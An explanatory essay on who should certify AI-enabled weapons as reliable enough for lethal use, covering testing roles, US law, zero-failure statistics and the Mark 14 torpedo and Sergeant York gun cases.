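# Who should certify that an AI system is reliable enough for lethal use

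## What certifying a weapon as reliable means, and who can do it

Armed forces use two kinds of AI system that are directly involved in killing. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Targeting software proposes or ranks targets, and a human approves them. Both make mistakes, so before a force fields either one, someone has to judge that it works well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. This readiness judgement counts as certification when it comes from a body whose approval the force requires or relies on.

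A weapon's manufacturer, the military unit that would use it and a government test centre can all offer an opinion on whether it is good enough to kill with, and they may well disagree. For example, a company might build a drone that recognises armoured vehicles and dives on them, and have a folder of successful trials. The brigade that would fly it might have watched a demonstration and want two hundred before spring. A government test centre might want six months of tests in which it could crash forty drones.

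### Four jobs

Certifying the drone involves four jobs, which arguments about who should certify often treat as one. First, someone produces the evidence by flying the drone, laying out the targets and recording what happens. Second, someone interprets the evidence by deciding which flights count, what to call a failure and what the results imply for combat. Third, someone with the authority to field the drone accepts the risk of doing so despite its known and unknown faults. Fourth, someone may have the power to stop its use.

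Whoever accepts a risk can usually refuse it, but the power to stop a weapon often lies with others, such as a legislature that withholds money or a supplier that will not deliver. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urge the Department of the Air Force (DAF) to settle these roles explicitly. Their report *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for officials to ask, at each stage of a system's life, who assesses each risk, who may accept it or call a halt, and who answers for a failure.

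Interpretation and risk acceptance are especially easy to confuse. A tester can report that the drone hits the wrong vehicle one time in fifty, but testing alone can't determine whether that rate is tolerable, because the answer depends on what the drone is for and what the brigade would use instead. A commander under bombardment may reasonably accept one in fifty, but has no authority to change the figure to one in five hundred. One speaker told the Academies' committee that some AI systems may perform so compellingly that leaders will have to field them without full trust. Such a decision can be defensible, as long as no one records it as a test result.

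### Developers, operators and independent testers

The company or government bureau that designed a system knows things about it that nobody else does, such as where the training data came from, which compromises went into the design, and which faults the engineers found and patched. It also wants the weapon adopted, for money or reputation or because its staff believe in it. Developer self-assessment tends to go wrong because designers test the weapon against their own idea of the job. If they never thought of snow, for example, they won't test the weapon in it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a related error, in which a programme calls an AI component ready because it runs properly inside the larger system, even though the algorithm still has faults. The Pentagon's long-standing technology readiness scale makes that error easier to make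 because it was designed for hardware. Developers may also have calibrated a system to pass the test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) includes in its analysis. This can happen without dishonesty if a team keeps adjusting its software until it passes, which in effect trains the software on the test.

Commanders and troops know the ground, the enemy and what they need the weapon to do, including uses that its designers never planned. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to destroy static targets such as buildings, which operators learned to use against moving vehicles. Operators want to win and survive, so they have strong reason to reject equipment that plainly does not work. Their experience is a much poorer guide to rare failures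 and to failures that harm other people. A crew may see a strike's explosion but never learn who was in the vehicle. Operators may also reject a weapon after one bad failure in front of the whole unit, even if it performs better than the one it replaces.

Autonomy weakens the operator's position further. A gunner can learn to correct for a sight that pulls to the left, but with an autonomous weapon nobody is there to correct for such errors. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook that this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

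An independent testing body, one that neither builds, buys nor uses the system, is skilled at designing tests and remembers how people in earlier programmes fooled themselves. It gains nothing when a weapon enters service. Its reputation depends on finding faults, which can bias it towards caution. It usually knows the particular system less well than the builder, buyer or user does, and it depends on others for access. It may test slowly or against an outdated threat. The Pentagon's guidebook lists cost and delay from burdensome or outdated testing among the risks of getting evaluation wrong, and delay also harms anyone the weapon would have protected. The opposite danger is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests of those it evaluates.

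Full independence in this sense is rare. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Pentagon's instruction on operational testing, calls each service's own test agency "independent". The agency is separate from the office that runs the weapon programme, but it reports to the chief of the service that will use the weapon. Partly for this reason, the Pentagon's test office, which Congress created in 1983, does its own analysis of the data for the programmes it oversees, separate from the agency's.

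### What the tests measure

Developmental testing takes place during design and checks whether a system meets its specification, while operational testing checks whether it does its job in combat. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is fit for use by "typical military users". In the traditional sequence described by the National Academies, a weapon that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and one that fails operational testing returns to the developmental stage.

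The imaginary drone could pass one phase and fail the other. It might recognise a tank at two kilometres on a clear day, as its specification requires, but fail when a tired conscript launches it at dusk while the enemy jams its radio. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says in a report on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. With AI, the boundary between the two phases also blurs, because developers keep retraining a model after troops have it. The Academies' committee found no clear distinction between the phases for AI capabilities.

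Operational testers report on a system's effectiveness and suitability. The Pentagon's instruction defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, and suitability as the degree to which the force can keep the system satisfactorily in field use. Reliability is one of many items listed under suitability, alongside maintainability, safety, logistics and training. In this narrow sense, a drone is reliable if it starts, flies and does not break down, even if it strikes the wrong target. People who ask whether an AI system is reliable enough for lethal use mean something wider, which includes effectiveness, safety and the ability to tell a target from a bystander.

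Even in the wide sense, "reliable" means nothing until someone states the use, the environment and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the drone's software flags 99% of the tanks it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the trucks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it flags 99 tanks and one truck, so 99% of its alarms are right. Over a road where 1,000 vehicles pass and only ten are tanks, the same software flags about ten tanks and about ten trucks, so half of its alarms are wrong. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, uses the terms recall, for the share of real targets that a system finds, and precision, for the share of its alarms that are correct. Between the test range and the road, recall stays at 99% but precision falls from 99% to 50%.

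The two errors also have different consequences. Missing a tank loses an opportunity to strike it and perhaps leaves nearby troops under threat, while wrongly flagging a truck as a target kills its driver. For a ship's last-ditch defence against incoming missiles, a miss may be worse than a false alarm, and a commander might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. A single accuracy score doesn't show these differences. It also leaves out the comparison that *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* asks testers to make between the AI system and whatever else could do the same task, including a human.

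### What a clean record proves

If the test centre flies the drone 30 times and it makes no mistake, that is good news, but it supports a weaker claim than most people would guess.

Let p be the true chance of failure on a single trial. If the trials are independent and p is the same every time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

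upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure.

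After the drone's 30 flights without a failure, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so the record is compatible with a drone that fails almost one time in ten. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights, all without a failure.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that a weapon failing 1 time in 100 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
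| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | effectively nil |

The last column shows that a weapon failing once in a hundred uses will get through 30 trials without a failure about three times out of four. If a force then uses that weapon ten thousand times, it will fail about a hundred times.

The lower the failure rate testers want to rule out, the more trials they need. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that leaves up to 31% of patients with hearing loss. Seven patients are enough to show with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below that, provided none of them loses hearing. Showing with 95% confidence that a missile fails less than once in 1,000 firings takes about 3,000 firings without a failure, which would cost three billion dollars at a million dollars a missile. If one missile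 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n for n firings, so the testers would need some 4,700 firings to support the same claim.

No weapon programme relies only on test firings without failures, and there is a respectable case that none should. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be candid than conservative. In their Bayesian approach, the assessor expresses everything already known as a prior (a spread of probabilities over the possible failure rates), then updates it with the trial results. The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing also endorses Bayesian methods, as a way to make the most of data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and simulation. This can greatly reduce the number of firings needed. But someone has to choose the prior, and a developer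 who starts out confident will need fewer firings to reach a confident conclusion. The more an assessment relies on evidence from outside the trials, the more it matters who interprets that evidence.

### Where the assumptions break

The formula holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. The Pentagon estimates in its guidebook that weather, terrain, background clutter and enemy action can combine into billions or trillions of different situations for an autonomous system. Testers who repeat one condition learn how much the system varies under it, but little about how it performs under the others. The National Academies' committee says deployed AI models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. A bound calculated from 3,000 flights over desert therefore applies only to desert, and using it for flights over a city would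 be a guess.

It is harder to notice when tests are not independent. Suppose the 30 clean flights were really three scenarios flown ten times each, and the drone always does the same thing in the same scenario. Then the test centre has three trials, not 30, and the bound is 63%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which studies the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant, shows that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software whose true failure rate is too high can still be very likely to get through long testing without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, shows that in some cases a record with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a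 few. One possible explanation is that a very long clean run may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

The count of failures must also be accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. On a test range, testers can count a weapon's failures fairly easily because they placed the targets themselves. In combat, if nobody investigates a strike on the wrong car, it is recorded as a success.

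An enemy who adapts undermines the formula more than bad weather does. Random trials estimate how often failures occur by chance, but an opponent searches for them, and once he finds a paint scheme or decoy that fools the drone, he will use it every day. A drone that fails once in 1,000 trials on the range can then fail almost every time at the front, even though the drone itself hasn't changed. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to include attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from and attacks that feed it deceptive inputs, but they can include only attacks they have thought of.

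Strictly, a retrained model is a new weapon with no record, so the trial count n returns to zero. Applying that rule to monthly updates would be impractical. The Academies' committee expects most later versions to need shorter testing than earlier ones, depending on how much has changed, but it agrees with the Pentagon's test office that any system capable of lethal effects needs an operational test before each substantive update reaches the field. When a trial exposes a fault and the engineers fix it, they may also want to discard the failure and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

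If a system keeps learning after deployment, test results describe it only as it was when tested, according to the Pentagon's guidebook. The 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) covers the distinct evaluation problems raised by AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves.

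### Five questions for any case

Whether anyone notices a broken assumption depends largely on who is checking and what they are allowed to do about it. Five questions help identify both for a given weapon. One set of answers comes from American law on major weapon programmes, chiefly Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

- Who designed the test? Whoever picks the conditions also picks which failures can appear. Under Section 4171, operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the director of the test office has approved the plan in writing. A contractor that helped to develop the system may take no part in setting the criteria for collecting data or assessing performance. Computer modelling and simulation alone do not count as an operational test.
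- Who held the raw data? A summary can leave out the flights that someone decided not to count. For AI systems the Pentagon's manual requires access in one direction and secrecy in the other: testers get the developer's datasets and trained models, and they keep back an independent set of test data that the developer never sees.
- Who paid the evaluator? Section 4171 charges the cost of the tests to the funds of the system under test. A programme that has overspent therefore has a motive to save on testing, although the director's approval of the plan extends to its projected funding.
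- Who could publish? The director's report must reach the defence committees of Congress in precisely the form in which the Secretary of Defense received it. The Secretary may attach comments but may not edit.
- Who could say no? A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the committees have the director's report. The report does not have to be favourable, and a Secretary can read a damning one and proceed. If the department decides to put the weapon into operational use before that point, the director reports as soon as practicable after the decision.

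## The Mark 14 torpedo, approved by the bureau that designed it

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep, sometimes exploded too early and often failed to explode when it hit. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the fleet's weapons, had designed the torpedo, tested it and declared it ready. The bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had held a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes since 1923. A weapon can be judged by its developer, its operator or an independent tester, but only the developer had a say before the war. The Navy then needed 21 months of fighting to find and fix the faults.

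The Mark 14 could travel 4,500 yards at 46 knots. Its most prized part was the secret Mark 6 exploder, which could set off the warhead when the torpedo hit a hull or when it sensed a ship's magnetism from below, where warships had no armour. On 8 May 1926 Newport fired a torpedo with the new magnetic device at an old submarine and sank it with the first shot. Rowland and Boyd (1953), in *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, report that Newport never repeated this destructive test before the war. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts two live shots, one of which failed.

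In later trials, the Navy replaced the warhead with a practice head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and could be reused. Crews also set practice torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship, to avoid damaging either. Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that a camera pointing upwards replaced the magnetic sensor, and that the Navy counted a test as a success if the torpedo went under the ship.

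### Running too deep

On 24 December 1941 the submarine USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing, although the captain had a textbook set-up for the last four. Other captains had similar patrols, and the Bureau at first blamed their mistakes. In late January 1942 it sent a team to Pearl Harbor, and the team blamed poor maintenance, poor training and timid captains. But Matthews quotes a staff officer who watched the inspection and recalled that the team's expert had found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures, and that he had caught the expert turning a torpedo's gyroscope backwards.

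The torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises with depth. Water flowing past the torpedo also changes the pressure on its skin, raising it at the nose and lowering it near the tail, where Newport had put the sensor. Milford, in a history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, explains that this effect grows with the square of the speed. At 45 knots, the extra pressure at the nose equals that of 88 feet of seawater. If the flow lowered the pressure at the sensor by only a tenth of that amount, the sensor would read almost nine feet too shallow, and the torpedo would dive that much too deep to match its setting.

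Newport should have caught this with the depth recorder that it put in test torpedoes. But the recorder also measured pressure, at a point on the practice head where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount. Suppose a crew sets the torpedo to run at depth s, the control sensor reads too shallow by e, and the recorder reads too shallow by r. The torpedo settles where its sensor reads s, which is at a true depth of s + e. The recorder then shows:

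recorded depth = s + e − r

If e and r are equal, the recorder shows exactly s, whether the torpedo is running one foot too deep or twenty.

This is a shared error, a fault that a system has in common with the means of testing it, so that the two agree while both are wrong. Repeating the test does not reveal it. A thousand runs at Newport would have produced a thousand clean records, and the formula for clean trials would have rated a torpedo that missed as highly reliable. Inspecting the recorder would not have helped much either, because it read correctly in still water and went wrong only at speed. Exposing a shared error takes a measurement that works in a different way, such as a hole in a net. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but nets drift and sag, so the staff trusted the recorder when the two measurements differed.

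The practice heads made matters worse because they stayed light while the Bureau, over several years, increased the explosive charge from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of the more powerful Torpex. A live torpedo was therefore heavier in the nose than the ones Newport tested, and ran deeper. Supporters of bigger warheads had assumed that the change would hardly affect how a torpedo ran, and the trials relied on the same assumption.

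An AI developer can easily do the same. Suppose one team labels both the training images and the test images for a drone, and wrongly believes that a certain type of water tanker is a missile launcher. The drone will learn to attack those tankers, and the test will count this as correct. Hiding the test images from the programmers, as the Pentagon now requires, doesn't expose the error if the same team labelled both sets.

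The Bureau had at least one good warning. In 1938 a destroyer command practising off Coronado, California, found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of rough handling and poor maintenance.

In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Further tests in early 1942 gave the same figure. According to HistoryNet, the Bureau reasoned that four feet would make little difference against a large warship, so the crews must be at fault. It did not notify the whole submarine force until 29 April.

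### Lockwood's nets

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had recently taken command of the submarines based in Western Australia, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran himself. On 20 June 1942 his men strung a large fishing net across a bay near Albany, and the submarine USS Skipjack fired three unarmed torpedoes through it. The men had made them weigh the same as live ones, which removed the problem with the practice heads. *Hit Or Miss*, in Invention & Technology, reports that two torpedoes set for 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and a third set for zero cut it at 11. On average, they ran just over 11 feet too deep.

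The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes properly. It had some reason to want more evidence, because with only three shots and so much scatter, the 95% confidence interval for the average depth error runs from about 3 to 20 feet. That range excludes zero error but includes the Bureau's own figure of four feet. Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's most senior officer, then intervened, and the Bureau investigated again. On 1 August it told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep.

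By the time of the first net test, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. Once crews knew the error, they could correct for it by setting torpedoes to run ten feet shallower. The permanent repair moved the pressure intake inside the middle of the torpedo, where the flow had little effect.

Lockwood needed so few shots because he was looking for a fault that affected every torpedo. A handful of trials is enough to show that such a fault exists, provided the testers' instrument doesn't have the same fault, but ruling out a rare fault takes many more.

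### The magnetic exploder

When torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded before they reached the target. Deep running had hidden this problem, since nobody expected a magnetic exploder to work when it passed far below a ship. Sometimes the two faults had cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at the side of a ship would run underneath, the magnetic exploder would set it off there, and the captain would report a hit.

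A ship's steel distorts the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed through the distortion, the change in the horizontal part of the field induced a voltage in a coil, which released the firing mechanism. This works best at high latitudes, where the earth's field points steeply downwards and the horizontal part changes fastest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the magnetic equator, the field is flatter, and the change is slower and peaks further from the keel. Newport did most of its testing at one magnetic latitude, but American submarines fought much of their war in the tropics. Shallower depth settings made the problem worse, because the torpedo met the ship's field some way from the hull. A badly adjusted exploder could go off 50 feet short of the ship.

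Operators had no chance to discover any of this in peacetime. To keep the device secret, the Bureau gave the fleet a lookalike without the magnetic part, and issued the real one only in the summer of 1941, in small numbers. In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained early explosions, the Bureau's chief sent an outside physicist, who found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The chief ordered corrections, but they were not enough, and the physicist had no power to delay the weapon.

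During the war, submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's analysis of their combat reports put the figure at no more than 2%. An early explosion can look just like a hit through a periscope. The worst day was 9 April 1943, when USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox says that seven would have hit but exploded too soon, and only one carrier suffered even light damage.

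The Bureau blamed faulty adjustment of the exploder's generator and ordered a redesign that used batteries. It also proposed increasing the arming distance from 450 to 700 yards and sent out instructions for different latitudes. Most captains wanted to disconnect the magnetic part, but their superiors refused. Some did it anyway and had to hide it, so they exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes, which made their reports poor evidence.

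Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, also had reports of early explosions from decoded Japanese radio messages. Cox and Milford date the order to disconnect the device to 24 June 1943, when Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, agreed to Lockwood's request. Rowland and Boyd put it a month later. In Australia, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie kept the device in use for months afterwards. Although he was now an operator, he still judged it as one of its developers. He had worked on its design at Newport and feared that if his submarines gave it up too, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war.

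### The contact exploder and the USS Tinosa

With the magnetic part disconnected, the torpedo relied on the contact mechanism alone, and crews began to report many more torpedoes that hit without exploding. The firing pin moved vertically, at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit at full speed, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides and could bend them, so the pin struck the percussion cap too weakly or missed it. The same mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but at 46 knots the forces were nearly twice as great. Glancing hits put less force on the pin, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later increases in speed cancelled the improvement.

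The Bureau again recommended a stronger spring before the end of 1942, but it had little reason to think the problem was urgent. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor, the operators' own headquarters, reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired.

On 24 July 1943, USS Tinosa found the Tonan Maru No. 3, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. The Submarine Force Museum recounts the attack from the patrol report of Tinosa's captain, Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit. Explosions from his early shots stopped the tanker. Daspit then fired nine more torpedoes at it, one at a time. All nine hit, and none exploded. He watched the eleventh torpedo strike the hull, turn right and leap out of the water, and wrote: "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this." He kept his last torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor.

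Because the target was stationary, Daspit could hardly have misjudged its speed or course, which ruled out most of the usual excuses. The attack also discredited the official figures. If contact exploders failed nine times in 1,800, and each failure was independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about one in 500 billion billion. Something was making them fail together, but the attack did not show Daspit what it was, and the base examined the torpedo he had saved and found nothing wrong.

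Lockwood's staff therefore tried to produce a dud they could take apart. Matthews reports that on 31 August they fired three live torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of an uninhabited island near Maui. Two exploded. A diver attached a line to the third torpedo's unexploded warhead, and the men who dismantled it found damage to the firing mechanism.

They then dropped warheads with a working exploder but no live explosive onto steel plates. Rowland and Boyd give the height as 900 feet, but this must be a misprint for 90, because a fall of about 94 feet produces an impact at 46 knots. Dropping a warhead was far cheaper than firing a torpedo, and the staff could see the result immediately. The tests confirmed that square hits were the most likely to fail, so captains could aim for glancing hits as a temporary remedy. Meanwhile, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates hung in Chesapeake Bay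 and reached the same diagnosis. The submariners made a lighter firing pin, the Bureau preferred a stronger spring, and the final version had both. By January 1944 the Mark 14 was reliable.

### How good was the Bureau's defence?

The Bureau was short of money and torpedoes. Between 1923 and 1934 the whole Navy's budget averaged less than $350 million a year, and a torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. Few officers wanted to destroy one in a test. This explains the lack of live firing, but not the lack of cheaper tests. A practice torpedo can be fired through a net without being destroyed, and dropping a dummy warhead from a crane costs very little. The magnetic exploder had also suffered less from budget cuts than other weapons. Rear Admiral William Blandy, who became the Bureau's chief in 1941, told Newport during the war that it could and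 should have done much of the work years earlier, even on peacetime funds.

The Bureau had better grounds for distrusting the crews. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what a torpedo had done. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that submarines claimed 211 sinkings in the Pacific in 1942, but Japanese records later supported only 109. If the Bureau had taken every complaint at face value, it would have chased many faults that didn't exist. But it mistakenly treated the crews' unreliability as a reason to trust its own tests, when it could have run better ones.

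*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a historical study of the controversy, treats the long denial as a predictable response to failure in a complex and risky technology. The German navy's experience lends this some support, since its torpedoes had almost the same faults and its ordnance officers responded in much the same way. Arrogance is another popular explanation, and Milford describes plenty of it at Newport. But if the study is right, more modest engineers might not have saved the Mark 14, because their recorder would still have shown the torpedo running at the correct depth.

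The crews knew within weeks that the torpedo was bad, but they were much less good at working out why. Each fault left the target afloat, and a captain at a periscope could not tell a torpedo that ran too deep from one that failed to explode. Lockwood's staff could separate the causes in tests with nets, cliffs and steel plates because they chose the conditions and changed one thing at a time. Lockwood also had the rank to make Washington listen. Several captains with the same complaints lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity, in some cases deservedly.

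Matthews argues that a law requiring independent operational testing would have kept the Mark 14 from being used in the war with these faults. That is likely for the exploder, given what one physicist found in a week, but less certain for the depth control, because an independent tester who borrowed Newport's recorder would also have passed the torpedo. Blandy's remedy was a permanent rule that the Navy test every torpedo device in conditions as close as possible to battle before adopting it, but he did not specify who should run the tests.

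## The Sergeant York gun and the Bradley vehicle, tested by the service that wanted them

The Mark 14 had no independent tester, but by 1985 the Pentagon's new test office could check the weapons the services wanted. One of its early cases was the Sergeant York, a US Army anti-aircraft gun with a computer that detected, classified and ranked targets. The Army designed and ran the tests for both the gun and the Bradley, an armoured vehicle whose critics included an Air Force colonel in the Secretary of Defense's office.

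The Army needed a gun that could keep up with its tanks and protect them from helicopters and ground-attack jets. Ford Aerospace mounted twin 40 mm guns on an M48 tank chassis and added a radar that Defense Media Network identifies as a modified version of the F-16 fighter's. The Army planned to buy 614 of the vehicles for about $4 billion.

According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the Sergeant York's radar tracked both the enemy aircraft and the gun's own shells, a laser measured the distance, and a computer predicted the aircraft's course and corrected the aim. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account that uses the gun's earlier name, said the soldiers would do little more than switch it on and pull the trigger when the computer signaled. Because a soldier still fired it, the gun was closer to today's targeting software than to an autonomous weapon. But a crew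 with seconds to react would have had little chance to check the computer's output.

The gun's computer had to aim where the aircraft would be when the shells arrived. A jet attacking at 450 knots covers about 230 metres a second, so even a slight turn while the shells are in the air can make them miss. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the programme, told Washington Monthly that no computer could handle a target that kept changing direction. The Army decided to use the gun mainly against helicopters instead.

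The radar also had trouble with hovering helicopters. It detected moving objects by the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when it bounces off something that moves, and a hovering helicopter hardly moves apart from its rotor. Officials who knew the test results told Stars and Stripes that the software could never reliably distinguish low-flying aircraft, especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills.

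### Production before proof

The Army wanted the Sergeant York quickly. Under a plan that began in 1977, Ford and General Dynamics would develop competing prototypes for 29 months with little government supervision, and the winner would start production while still finishing the design. The general who picked the two finalists recalled telling the programme manager to keep other people out. To limit the risk, the Army relied on proven components, fixed prices and an unusually broad warranty.

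The plan did hold down costs, according to *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. A similar plan had worked for a rocket launcher, which the Army fielded in just over six years. But that launcher didn't have to find its own targets or hit moving ones. The Sergeant York combined proven parts into an unproven system. The warranty gave little protection against this risk, because it covered only the contract's specifications, which the gun had to meet under controlled conditions. Ford did not have to fix a fault that appeared only in operational testing.

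The fixed prices also pressured officials to continue the program. The Army could buy each year's guns at a good price if it ordered by a set date, whether or not the gun had been shown to work. When GAO urged caution, the Department of Defense replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money.

Washington Monthly reports that in the 1980 competition, Ford's prototype scored nine hits to its rival's 19 and never hit a drone that represented a plane. Ford won the contract anyway, in May 1981. The magazine also reports that Ford's team included four recently retired three-star Army generals, and that Ford then hired the colonel who had supervised the competition. When a review board approved production in May 1982, the highest-ranking Army official present was James Ambrose, who had overseen the gun's development as a vice president of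 Ford Aerospace. None of this proves that anyone distorted a result, but ties this close make it easier for a contractor to capture the officials who judge its weapon.

Three months before the board met, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) had warned that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential. The Army's test agencies then judged a prototype unfit for testing and abandoned a seven-month trial of its reliability, so the project manager and Ford ran a smaller trial themselves. Connor (1984), a GAO official, gave the Senate an example of how little Congress learned about such tests. To show that the gun was durable, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive it 4,000 miles, but fired about 3,600 rounds and drove it less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army reported only that testers had completed fewer events than planned.

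Ford's own assessment was more candid than that data sheet. It credited the gun with meeting 18 of 26 contract specifications in a 1984 test. The unresolved specifications included classifying targets and hitting aircraft that flew straight.

By then the Pentagon's leaders had refused to let the Army buy a third batch until it ran a more realistic test. The Army tested three guns for five days in July 1984, while Ford maintained the guns and processed the data. The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency reported that the gun could find, track and engage several aircraft but had trouble keeping up with tanks.

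Washington Monthly called the test rigged. It reported that the target, a helicopter drone, carried a lens that strengthened its radar reflection, and that the gun still could not find the drone until the Army had fitted four lenses. The Army explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone and would reflect more. This would justify some strengthening, but an unnamed Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that the Army had used many times more than it needed. GAO, more mildly, considered the test inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and the numbers were too small.

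### The latrine fan

Adam (1987) warned in *The Sergeant York gun* that not every published story about the weapon was necessarily true, and gave two examples that are better known than any of the gun's test results. In one story, the turret swung towards the reviewing stands during an exercise at Fort Bliss on 4 February 1982 and sent senior officers running for cover. In the other, the radar mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter rotor.

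The fan story at least has a traceable origin. Washington Monthly credits it to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade publication Defense Week, and says Ford officials phoned to ask him to call the fan a "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If so, they were disputing the type of fan, not the incident. The story is also physically plausible, since Doppler radar responds to spinning blades. But GAO's history of the tests mentions neither story, and the case against the gun doesn't depend on either.

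### Four verdicts on the same test

From December 1984 to May 1985, the Army tested production guns against the contract. The guns met 141 of 163 specifications, but Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. The gun was supposed to average 37 hours between failures serious enough to affect its mission, and the evaluators estimated that it averaged 21. If such failures come at a constant rate, the chance of operating for 24 hours without one is e^(−24/21), or 32%. Even at the specified 37 hours, the chance would have been only 52%.

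The operational test then ran from April to June 1985. In simulated 30-minute battles, aircraft attacked a force protected by either Sergeant Yorks or the Army's existing gun, the Vulcan. The Army had decided in advance that the Sergeant York had to cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36% to pass. GAO describes four evaluations of the results, three of them by the Army.

| Evaluator | Use of the data | Conclusion |
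|---|---|---|
| Army's Combat Developments Experimentation Center | Gave less weight to the 51 valid trials than to more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency | Left out trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the pass mark, but broke down too often and took too long to repair |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the trial results | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
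| The Pentagon's test office | Reviewed the same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

The Army's two test organisations both had defensible methods. The experimentation centre worried that 51 trials under varying conditions were too few to support a conclusion, so it counted opportunities. But opportunities within one battle share crews, terrain and weather, so they are not independent trials. The test agency left out trials without a threat, which was reasonable if it had set that rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could have chosen the rule to exclude inconvenient trials. GAO does not report when the agency set the rule.

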